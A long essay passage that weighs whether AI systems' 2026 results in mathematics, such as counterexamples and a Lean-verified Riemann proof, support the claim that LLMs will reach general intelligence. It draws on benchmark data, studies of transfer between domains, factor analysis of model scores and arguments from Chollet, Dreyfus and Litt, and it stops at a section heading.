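The model began with Erdős's construction, a square grid whose points correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some distances occur so often in the grid because of how these numbers factor. The model moved to larger number systems, which have a similar structure in many more dimensions and contain far more elements of length one. Projecting part of such a system onto the plane gives the points. Specialists in algebraic number theory already had theorems guaranteeing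 that suitable systems exist, but hardly anyone had expected them to matter for a question about points in the plane.

OpenAI gave the model a collection of Erdős problems, and it produced this proof in one go. It was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one built specially for mathematics. People chose the problems, then checked and improved the proof. Sawin, for example, saw that a single prime number was enough where the model had used many.

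In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians consider why people had missed the disproof. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks a good mathematician would have needed to spend serious time on the question, try to disprove what Erdős believed, keep trying to generalise his grid, and know enough number theory to finish. Few people met all four conditions. W. T. Gowers, a Fields medallist, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. He suspects the list here is fairly short, starting with "look for a counterexample". He was relieved that the model had not found a proof that needed a major new idea, but he would still have recommended the paper to one of the best journals in mathematics without hesitation, and he bet that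 progress would not level off.

The second result came in July, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. He had found the counterexample with the company's model Claude Fable. If a polynomial map has a constant, non-zero Jacobian determinant, it can be reversed near every point. According to the conjecture, the whole map can then be reversed too. Alpöge's map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, so it cannot be reversed.

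Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, that checking the example takes only a brief calculation. Finding it by brute force looks very unlikely, because 1,299 coefficients must all vanish, while a general polynomial of that degree has only 120 to adjust. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently checked the counterexample by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that Alpöge's announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample. Mathematicians then worked out a geometric explanation, which the formula alone did not supply.

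The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says roughly that the prime numbers are spread along the number line as evenly as possible. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof that he had produced with Claude. It is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes who did what. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's argument uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and supplied other crucial steps. Alpöge admits he is not yet expert in those parts.

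The communities behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. They also confirmed that the statement at the top of the code is the real Riemann hypothesis. But nobody yet understands the argument. Claude's explanation in ordinary language ran to more than a quarter of a million pages, and Alpöge chose not to release it. James Maynard of Oxford told the Hindustan Times that it is too early to say how much the proof builds new theory and how much it uses existing techniques.

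These results refute the broadest form of the objection, because nobody had laid out the possible moves and no tester knew the answer. But in all three cases people had posed the question decades earlier, and everyone agreed on what would count as an answer. The results therefore don't show whether a model could have chosen those questions. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the Riemann proof, doubts it. In July he told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, that machines are "abysmal" at asking questions, and that the ones they ask are boring, obviously true or obviously false. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at asking questions too.

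### What a proof checker changes

Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from the previous ones, so a model can write thousands of flawed arguments and lose only time and money. Suppose each attempt at a theorem has a one in 1,000 chance of being right. After 3,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is about 95% (1 − 0.999^3000), and Lean will identify it. Without a checker, somebody has to find the right proof among 3,000 that may all look convincing.

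A fairly good check is much less useful than a perfect one. If 3,000 attempts include about three right answers, a check that lets through 1% of the wrong attempts will accept those three and about 30 wrong ones. The time each check takes matters just as much. If each were a week-long laboratory experiment, one laboratory would need about 58 years to check all 3,000 attempts.

Mathematics and software with good tests are checkable domains, meaning that people or programs can verify a proposed answer easily and reliably. This also helps with training, because developers can automatically reward a model for each answer that passes. The evaluation organisation METR suggests this as one possible reason why LLMs now make discoveries. In spring 2025, commentators were still asking why they had made none.

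One drawback of Lean is that a model may find a correct argument and still fail to formalise it. OpenAI's proof about unit distances takes 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version that others later wrote runs to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

### How often the models succeed

Famous proofs reveal little about how often models fail. Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not", and Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that this leaves the number of attempts unknown. They built a test to measure how often models succeed. Bloom picked 68 open Erdős problems that he considered especially hard and interesting, and each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per problem.

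Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. The table also includes Epoch AI's less systematic attempts with larger budgets, along with three other efforts whose failures are public. The figures for AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by trial and selection, come from Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, and Adamczewski and Bloom report the other two.

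| System | Problems attempted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 67, from several fields | Improved the best known result on 23, equalled it on 36 |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues' proof-search agent | 353 Erdős statements, of very mixed difficulty | Settled 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, $300 per problem | 68 hard Erdős problems | Settled 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, all attempts, over $220,000 in total | The same 68 | Settled 5 |
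| Four AI systems, second round of First Proof | 10 research problems with unpublished human solutions | At least one passing grade on 7 |

A single successful attempt by GPT-6 Astra cost between $47 and $1,384. Including failed attempts, the five solutions averaged about $44,000 each. The successes were also concentrated on a few problems. GPT-6 Astra solved one in all six attempts and another in all four, but made 172 attempts at problems it never solved. The calculation with 3,000 attempts depends on every attempt having some chance of success, but the model seems to have had little or no chance on most of the listed problems at these budgets.

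According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 hard open problems on the list by 29 October, after about two months. Many of these solutions were in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. It is difficult to judge how typical such successes are, because AI companies have disclosed little about how many problems they try and what they spend.

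### Why the same models fail in a simulated room

GPT-6 Astra settled two of Bloom's problems for under $300 each, but in LongChang's simulated rooms it found and established the altered law in only about one in six runs. It seems odd that a system capable of research mathematics would miss a strange law in a room with some balls and a box.

Part of the puzzle arises because a famous proof is the best of an unknown number of attempts, while the score in the rooms is an average over all runs. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on Bloom's list was 3%, lower than in the rooms. But the rooms ought to be far easier than problems that specialists have studied for decades, so some of the puzzle remains.

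Training probably explains much of it. Developers can reward a model for every proof that Lean accepts, but they have had less reason to reward it for noticing that a ball rolled oddly. If this is the main cause, a pass in an invented world predicts success mostly in checkable domains, and a failure there is weak evidence about mathematical ability. Scores in invented worlds could also rise quickly without much change in research ability, because these worlds are checkable too and developers could train on them.

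Large budgets explain some of the most spectacular results. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* says that OpenAI's September work on part of another famous problem, about the equations of fluid flow, reportedly used $15 million and 10,000 AI systems working in parallel. The $15 million is 50,000 times the budget for one of Bloom's problems. Toy tests run on small budgets, so they may underestimate what a well-funded effort could achieve. But more money brings diminishing returns. Epoch AI spent about 11 times as much on all its attempts as on the benchmark run, and the number of solved problems rose from two to five.

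People also help by choosing the problem. Many discoveries came from very simple prompts, but METR points out that such prompts can hide expertise in picking problems, training the model and verifying the answer. An experiment in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) shows how much a prompt can reveal about the answer. Agents had to find a timing-based measure that could tell particles apart under varied conditions. Excluding a control group, three of 15 agents succeeded. All three had a prompt that named candidate measures, while none of the five agents with a fully open prompt succeeded.

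If choosing the question is what models lack, the mathematical record overstates their ability to do research alone, and so do tests that tell the model which variables matter. Performance in free exploration would then be a better predictor of that ability. But choosing the question can't be all they lack, because in LongChang GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the time even with a clue specific to the room.

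Another possible explanation is that models stop too early. Bloom credits the unit distance model with superhuman patience, and in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* his co-author Jacob Tsimerman says that AIs can explore unpromising territory for longer than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed. Yet in DiscoverPhysics, Claude Opus 4.7 once submitted a wrong theory with most of its rounds unused. Lean rejects incomplete proofs, so a model that has to pass its check can't finish early, whereas a simulated room accepts any report. If this is the cause, better scaffolding could raise scores in toy worlds quickly, and present failures make models look weaker than they are. But laboratory experiments have no automatic check for unfinished theories either, so the same failures would be a good guide to how models would perform in experimental science.

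The unit distance proof doesn't fit this last explanation well, since the model wrote it in one go, without scaffolding to search through proof strategies. The model's persistence must have come from training. Training therefore deserves the most weight of the four explanations, though money and the choice of problems account for much of the gap between the famous proofs and the typical result. So, contrary to the reply about the core of research, failure in an invented world is poor evidence about domains where answers can be checked. It is still some evidence about other domains.

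### Research without a checker

Medicine and materials science have no automatic checker like Lean. In these fields, either the model has to recognize when the evidence contradicts its claim, or a person has to run the experiment that shows the claim is wrong.

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, reported an example of the second kind in May 2025. Its system Robin is a group of LLM agents that read papers, propose experiments and analyse the results. Robin proposed treating dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, by helping a layer of cells behind the retina clear away debris. Researchers tested its candidate drugs on such cells in a dish, and ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, helped them clear more debris. Robin also proposed a follow-up experiment to find out how the drug worked, and Robin's analysis of the results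 pointed to a gene that helps cells pump out fats.

The cycle of hypothesis, test and revision therefore worked on living cells, where the results were not built into a simulator. But people chose the disease and did the bench work, and many drugs that work in a dish fail in patients. This is also only one published success, and we don't know for how many other diseases the same approach would have failed.

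In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied how agents reach their answers. They ran three models more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas. In one, the agent identifies unknown ions by adding reagents to a simulated solution, and in another it operates a real atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by touch. They then labelled the steps in a sample of the reasoning traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, changes of belief and so on.

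In 68% of the traces, the agent gathered evidence but did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%, and it tested one hypothesis in several independent ways in just 7%. Agents were also unreliable on the two chemistry tasks that depend most on hypotheses, where the chance that an agent would succeed every time fell below 5% within four to six repeated trials.

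Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the way these agents work cannot justify the knowledge they produce. That is too strong as a verdict on AI in late 2026. The study tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all well behind the best current models. The 68% is the share of traces in which the fault appears, so one overlooked reading may be enough for a trace to count, and it is hard to judge how bad the figure is without one for human chemists. The rate was highest, at 82%, on tasks where the agent mainly follows a procedure and ignoring a reading may do little harm. It was still high, at 60%, on tasks that require hypotheses.

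The study also found that scaffolding accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, against 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. But the two scaffolds were simple loops that differed mainly in how the model called its tools. Yu and colleagues' more elaborate scaffold raised scores substantially in invented worlds. The small effect that Ríos-García and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence of what better scaffolds could do.

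A newer experiment suggests that later models have the same fault. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers gave Claude agents biological data to analyse and then altered the data. Harmless changes, such as renaming the genes, did not change the agents' answers, as they should not. When the researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer, the agents noticed, but they often gave the same answer anyway and still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. They often kept their answer even when the altered evidence contradicted it.

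This result weakens the second step more than low scores in invented worlds do, because an agent that keeps its answer when the data change may not have got the answer from the data. That failure could do great harm in a hospital, but it does little in mathematics, where Lean rejects a false proof regardless of the model's confidence.

### Whether discovery has sped up

If models can do real research, fields should eventually advance faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a note from August 2026, looks for changes of pace in public records, whether or not anyone credits AI. The sharpest change is in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use. Developers of the data-transfer program cURL disclosed nine in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the count went from six to 39 by early August, and AI found at least 18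 of the 39. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly, so the extra finds may matter less on average. Some of the rise may also reflect how much people have spent on looking.

METR thought mathematics had probably accelerated too, but by less. Monthly combinatorics papers on the main preprint server almost doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, though paper counts are a poor measure of discoveries. AI had also helped solve three problems from five well-known lists of open problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. METR called this weak evidence. It would look stronger now, because the count of solved problems predates both OpenAI's 700 proofs and the Riemann hypothesis result.

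METR found no clear acceleration in seven long-running records of algorithmic progress. One is the nanoGPT speedrun, in which competitors try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on given hardware. AI was credited with five contributions, which made up a fairly small share of the total progress. The pace picked up from September 2025, after eight months with little movement, and uncredited AI use may explain some of that. The chess program Stockfish kept getting stronger at about its usual rate, and the best proven limit on how fast computers can multiply very large matrices had not improved since 2024.

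These flat records fit poorly with the idea that AI advances wherever answers are easy to check. Anyone can time a training run or play two chess programs against each other, yet progress in these areas has not sped up as it has in finding vulnerabilities. METR was surprised too, because a January 2026 paper had reported improving the best known result on all five optimisation problems it tried, with a simple model and very little computing power. Perhaps decades of human effort have left few easy gains in the older contests, or companies have spent far less on them than on hunting for vulnerabilities.

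The nanoGPT record measures a small piece of AI research, so it matters most for the version of the argument in which LLMs reach AGI by speeding up that research. Up to August, the record gave this version little support, though it is a less direct measure than trials in which AI systems do AI research themselves. METR also thinks it quite plausible that AI companies are finding more efficient methods at an increasing rate and keeping them secret, in which case the public record would not include them.

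## From science to other kinds of thinking

The third step is to infer from an AI's ability in research that it can do the other things people do with their minds, such as settling a quarrel between colleagues or teaching a bored teenager. This step is demanding because AGI requires breadth, so a system's weakest ability matters more than its best one.

### The argument from the hardest problem

Within days of the Riemann proof, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued on X that superintelligence is arriving. Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* sets out his argument. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model began to do extremely well on the AIME, an American mathematics contest for teenagers. Wang says the contest's hardest problems take more raw intellect than the daily work of engineers or business people. He argues that from then on, models had enough intellect for such work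 but lacked knowledge of each field, context and the ability to act over many steps. Developers supplied much of this over the next two years, and models became good at coding and cybersecurity.

Wang thinks the Riemann hypothesis now relates to research as the AIME once related to office work. If the Riemann hypothesis is harder than the hardest problems in nearly every other field, intellect no longer holds AI back in those fields either. In *Superintelligence is arriving*, Raj (2026) quotes Wang as saying that the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Wang counts AI research among the easier fields, and Hindustan Times reports that he expects models to automate their own improvement soon.

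He has one good piece of evidence, which is that anyone who dismissed the AIME scores in 2024 would have badly underestimated what models could do for programmers in 2026. But developers also trained those models heavily on code, so we can't tell how much the mathematics contributed.

The argument is weakest in assuming that all intellectual work lies on one ladder, so that whoever reaches the top rung must have passed the others. GPT-6 Astra has settled open Erdős problems, yet it usually failed in LongChang's simulated rooms, which should be many rungs lower on Wang's ladder. Wang could answer that the rooms test experimentation, which is on his list of remaining gaps. That reply saves the argument only by conceding a large part of science outside mathematics. If he doesn't count designing a test and noticing an odd result as intelligence, he is using the word only for what AI can already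 do.

Researchers at OpenAI make a more careful claim, which Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu discussed in an April 2026 episode of OpenAI's podcast, *What happens now that AI is good at math?* According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Bubeck says that the company's training methods are general, so progress in other sciences should follow. He measures progress by how long a stretch of human thinking a model can imitate. He says this was minutes two years earlier and days or even a week by that spring, and the next target is weeks and months. His colleague Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's entry for the International Mathematical Olympiad, told Scientific American that the aim was to develop methods that "don't just work for math".

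Bubeck's claim is about whether training methods carry over to other fields, while Wang's is about whether ability does. If Bubeck is right, a company can make a model good at contract law by training it on contract law, as long as it can score the answers. Researchers can test separately whether a model trained only on mathematics also gets better at contract law.

### Why scores rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single general ability behind them all. Language models show the same pattern, more strongly. In the simplest account of it,

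score = loading × common factor + remainder

or, in symbols, x_ij = λ_j g_i + e_ij. Here x_ij is the score of model i on test j, measured in standard deviations above or below the average model. The common factor g_i is one number for each model, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The loading λ_j is one number for each test, and it equals the correlation between that test and the common factor. The remainder e_ij is whatever is peculiar to this model on this test.

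Suppose models average 60 points on a coding test, with a standard deviation of 15, and the test has a loading of 0.95. A model with a common factor score of 1.2 should score 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14 standard deviations above average, or about 77 points. If it scores 80, the remainder is 3 points. Remainders on this test have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31 test standard deviations, or just under 5 points, so the common factor predicts the score well.

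For a negotiation test with the same average and spread but a loading of 0.3, the predicted score is 65 points. The actual score typically differs from that by 14 points in either direction, so the prediction is nearly useless. The two tests would correlate at only 0.95 × 0.3 ≈ 0.29. How well scientific ability predicts other abilities therefore depends on their loadings, which someone has to measure one by one.

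In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) estimated the common factor in 19 models' scores on five tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. This factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with the usual 40–60% in human test batteries. The tests' loadings on this factor ranged from about 0.93 to 0.98. In an earlier study of 591 models, Ilić and Gignac found that the common factor accounted for about 66% of the variation.

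A correlation like this can arise without any general ability. Among children aged four to fourteen, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, not because being taller improves vocabulary. Release dates could have the same effect for models, since later models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the common factor still explained 77% of the variation, so release dates explain only part of the correlation. But other differences and similarities between models could also contribute to it. Models released in the same month differ in size and amount of training, they learn from overlapping text, and companies tune them for the same famous tests.

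For forecasting, it may not matter whether the models have one general ability. If bigger budgets raise every score, the scores will keep rising with budgets either way. This seems to me the best use of the correlation, but it has two limits. All five tests use text questions with easily marked answers, so they don't measure how strongly negotiation or a year-long project would load on the common factor. Scores can also stop rising together when developers push one ability much harder than the rest, as they have done with mathematics and code since late 2024.

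Krakauer thinks the correlation between models' scores on different tests has begun to break down. On a battery of four tests, the common factor explained 92% of the variation among models from the year to March 2024, 80% over the next six months, and 64% once reasoning models arrived. The last figure comes from just four models, so it hardly counts as evidence. He also sees specialisation in the remainders, the parts of the scores that the common factor doesn't explain, which correlate at −0.24 on average across pairs of tests. But that figure is mostly a product of the method. When five tests have nearly equal loadings and the common factor is calculated from those same five scores, each model's remainders must roughly cancel out, so the average correlation will be about −1/4 whether or not the models specialise.

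### What mathematics training does to other skills

A direct way to test transfer is to train a model on mathematics alone and measure how its other abilities change. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first surveyed more than 20 open models that had become good at mathematics, and found that most had not improved as much in other areas. The training method best predicted transfer. Some models had learned by imitating worked solutions, and others by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and gets a reward when the final answer is right.

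The team then trained two copies of the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement. Both became much better at mathematics. On one year's AIME, imitation raised the score from 13% to 52% and reinforcement raised it to 56%. On other tasks, imitation cut the score for following instructions from 69.2% to 42.3% and the coding score from 29.7% to 21.9%, while reinforcement left the instruction score about the same and raised the coding score by 11 points. For about a year, this was the best controlled evidence that training on mathematics can make a model better at other things.

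Four studies complicate it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) used problems from the same source on Qwen3-14B and a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) compared training on mathematics, science questions, puzzles and logic, with 5,000 problems from each. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu et al., 2026) compared mathematics with open-ended conversation, and *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté et al., 2026) compared mathematics with code and simple computer games. The table gives scores in percent, all for reinforcement learning.

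| Study | Model | Task tested | Before | After mathematics | After other training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Coding | 29.7 | 40.6 | |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | |
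| Cheng and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | Using software tools | 43.3 | 52.6 | |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Logic puzzles | 21.3 | 30.3 | 97.7 (logic) |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Open-ended conversation | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 (conversation) |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | Mixed reasoning problems | 56.0 | 62.3 | 63.5 (games) |

Whether mathematics training raises or lowers a model's scores in other areas depends on the model. Cheng and colleagues found that, on 14 tests outside mathematics, Qwen's scores rose on eight and fell on six after the training, while Gemma's rose on four and fell on ten, though several of the changes were tiny. Their explanation is that reinforcement mostly changes which strategies a model tends to use. On 240 questions, the trained Qwen used an average of 2.7 different approaches per question, down from 3.2.

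That can help a model on one task and hurt it on another. Suppose a model picks approach A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and only A and B earn a reward in mathematics. In the limiting case that the team analyses, training removes C and keeps the ratio of A to B, so A rises to 67% and B to 33%. Tasks that need A become a little easier for the model, but it can no longer do tasks that need C, which it used to manage one time in ten.

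Some of the gains also seem to come from models giving usable answers more often, not from better reasoning. Yang and colleagues found that mathematics training raised their model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 10.7% to 19.6%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A model that scores below chance is probably failing to give a usable answer, and the improvement may show only that it fails less often. Huan's and Cheng's teams gave the same planning test to Qwen3-14B before any additional training, and it scored 10.7% and 54.3% respectively. Since the starting score can depend this much on how the test is given, a large gain from a low starting score is weak evidence of better reasoning.

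Training on other tasks can also improve mathematics. Yin and colleagues trained a model only on chat requests, with rewards from a second network that predicted which replies people prefer, rather than from checks against known answers. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, close to the 79.8% reached with mathematics training. Yang's team found that training in any of their four fields raised mathematics scores by 18 to 26 points. They suspect that the model's original training text contained so much mathematics that almost any further training brought out its existing ability. If so, part of the apparent transfer is the model getting better at using what it had already learned.

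These results favour Bubeck over Wang. Practice in a field works very well in that field: scores on logic puzzles rose from 21% to 98%, whereas mathematics alone added nine points. The conversation result also suggests that the method doesn't need a perfect checker, because a network that predicts human preferences was enough. But another language model judged the conversations, and a reply it rates highly isn't always good advice. Specialised practice can also undo earlier learning. When Yang and colleagues trained on science first and mathematics second, the science score fell from 38% to 25%. Mixing the fields avoided most of the damage.

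All these models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones may generalise better from the same training. The leading companies also train on many fields at once, so their models can become broad without any transfer between fields. Most of the breadth so far probably came about this way, which requires the companies to find data and a way of scoring for each new kind of work.

### Skill and the speed of learning

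François Chollet, the co-founder of the ARC Prize, made a deeper objection in 2019 when he argued that a high benchmark score doesn't imply general intelligence, because benchmarks measure skill and developers can produce skill with enough training data. By intelligence he means the efficiency with which a system turns limited experience into skill at something new. If one person needs 100 games to reach a given standard at chess and another needs 100,000, they play equally well, but the first is far more intelligent on Chollet's measure.

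The logic result above looks much less impressive by this measure. The puzzles describe an island where some people always lie and the rest always tell the truth, and the solver has to work out who is who. To reach 98%, the model made about 600,000 attempts (eight answers to each of 5,000 puzzles, repeated 15 times), whereas most people learn how to solve them after a handful.

Chollet's current test, ARC-AGI-3, tries to measure efficiency directly. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game behaves, and plan. The games use no language or outside knowledge. Chollet (2026) reported in March that people could solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The staff reviewed 160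 replays and found that models often understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. Opus 4.7 had made much the same mistake with the flipping force in DiscoverPhysics.

Those scores describe last spring's models working with little help. By the end of July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a scaffolded system called Tycho at 100% on the public demonstration games, at a cost of $2,986. Tycho can write a program that simulates the game, test it for errors, and use it to plan. Another entry, Retrodict, requires the model to show that its proposed rules reproduce everything seen so far before it makes another move. Tycho's 100% isn't comparable with the 0.43%, because the 0.43% comes from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, while developers can build a scaffold around the public games. Still, the result suggests that models can learn an unfamiliar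 game while playing it, if a scaffold makes them test their ideas.

The best reply to Chollet is that learning efficiency matters less for a system that needs to learn only once. A company that needs 600,000 attempts to teach a model bookkeeping can then run a million copies, while every human trainee has to start from scratch. I think this reply succeeds for common kinds of work, which offer plenty of practice. It doesn't cover situations that provide little experience, such as a new disease, the politics of one office, or an opponent you will meet only once. Much valuable work involves such situations, including research at the frontier.

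### The monkey and the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, complained that its researchers kept treating each success as a first step towards general intelligence. He called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar criticism in 2021, when her list of fallacies about AI began with the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. Chess is the standard example. People once considered it the height of human thought, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 could only play chess.

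A more recent version comes from Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, which draws on a programmer's memories of computer graphics conferences. Each year the animated films shown there looked astonishingly real, until the next year's films made the old hair or shadows look like a cartoon. The piece suggests that we are so impressed by each new AI model that we can't see what it lacks until a better one comes along.

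This is a direct problem for Wang's argument. His claim that only know-how, plumbing and experimentation remain depends on a complete list of what general intelligence requires, and nobody has one. Chess players could have drawn up a similar list in 1997.

But the chess machine is a poor comparison for present models. Its builders could not have used the same program for law or biology, whereas the general-purpose model that disproved Erdős's conjecture came from methods that also produce models that can program and tutor. The monkey story works because climbing taller trees never gets anyone closer to a rocket. The two sides disagree about whether more training of the present kind is like climbing taller trees, so the story can't settle the dispute. The fallacy is a good reason to reject any claim that AI is, say, 80% of the way there, but it isn't a reason to think the remaining distance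 is long.

### Uneven machines and uneven people

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, doubts that ability falls on a single scale even within mathematics. In an interview with Epoch AI, recorded before the big proofs of 2026, he called intelligence "a very high-dimensional object". He proves theorems that mathematicians he considers far better than himself have not proved, and perhaps could not, because they think in different ways. He expects the same of AI, which may solve many interesting research problems and still be unable to solve some that people can.

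He also thinks the same test can measure different things in people and in models. A person facing a hard problem usually lacks some fact and has to guess it and then prove it, which takes a lot of reasoning. A model that has absorbed the whole literature already has the fact. Litt said that a person who could match the models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, would probably be a very successful researcher, but that the models were not. His interviewer, Greg Burnham, had data consistent with this view. The problems are rated for how much background, calculation and creativity they need. Models did worse on problems that needed more background or calculation, but their scores did not vary with the creativity rating. We may therefore learn little about machines from the loadings that psychologists have measured in people.

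Some of his forecasts are already out of date. He gave about a 15% chance that an existing approach would lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within ten years, and it took less than one. He also thought models were weak at number theory, which includes the Riemann hypothesis. That should lower confidence in any list of things AI is bad at, including his, because its weaknesses can change within months. His general point still holds, because a model can become good at number theory while remaining bad at something else.

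The usual reply is that people are uneven too, which is where Litt's argument starts. We call people generally intelligent although no one person can do most jobs, so it seems unfair to demand more of a machine. But human unevenness does less harm, because people have different weaknesses. A firm whose engineer can't write hires someone who can. Litt noted that there were only three or four strong models, and that they tended to solve the same problems. If every leading model has the same weakness, buying another model won't help, and a person has to step in.

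A second reply is that the unevenness is real but doesn't matter much. Truly new ideas are rare in human work too. Most people mostly apply methods they were taught, and Newton's laws took centuries to find even though the data was already available. So a system of limited generality might do nearly all the work, with people helping on the rest. On this view, a model that handles 99% of the problems in a field could make the field almost 100 times faster.

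That figure assumes that the last 1% of problems takes 1% of the time. If the model does its share instantly, the speed-up is one divided by the fraction of the original time that people still have to put in. If the hardest 1% of problems takes up 20% of researchers' time, which seems quite possible, the field gets only five times faster. A fivefold speed-up would still transform AI research, and it would not require a system that can do everything. Litt himself expects large gains from machines that are not very capable, because in most areas of mathematics only about ten people understand what a given question means, and none of them has had time to try it.

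## Whether the architecture lacks something that science tests miss

Suppose LLMs can do research, and the methods that made them good at mathematics will also make them good at law and management. The fourth step of the argument adds that LLMs can reach AGI without a new kind of idea, because nobody has found a barrier. "No barrier" can mean that an LLM could in principle compute the answers, that ordinary training will find the needed abilities, or that AGI needs nothing else. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all three.

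### What a transformer can do in principle

The in-principle claim is true. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved a strong form of it. A function is computable if some program can work out its value for every valid input in a finite time, however long. The team proved that a single transformer of fixed size can compute every computable function, provided it gets the right prompt. In symbols, there is a transformer Γ such that every computable function φ has a prompt π_φ with

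readout(Γ(π_φ, x)) = φ(x)

for every valid input x. Here Γ(π_φ, x) is everything the transformer writes after reading the prompt and the input, and "readout" extracts the answer from that text.

To prove this, the team invented a small programming language that works on two endless tapes of zeros and ones. Its seven instructions are move left, move right, write 0, write 1, jump to another line if the current cell holds 0, jump if it holds 1, and stop. Any program can be translated into this language, and the translation serves as the prompt. The team then hand-designed a transformer that carries out the instructions one at a time and records its progress in a written chain of thought. It needs that record because a transformer that answers without intermediate steps can't determine whether an arbitrarily long string contains an odd or even number of ones. A program that takes t steps on a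 conventional machine takes on the order of t log t written steps, so a million steps become something like 20 million.

This transformer is an interpreter that runs whatever program is in the prompt, so before it can discover a law of physics, somebody has to write a program that discovers laws of physics. A home computer from the 1980s with unlimited memory could run the same program, and nobody took home computers as a sign that AGI was near. Nobody trained this transformer, and the proof assumes exact arithmetic, so the proof is no evidence that learning from text and rewards would produce such a network. Even if training did produce one, AGI would still need the programs. The theorem refutes only the claim that transformers can't express general reasoning at all.

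### What one success can refute

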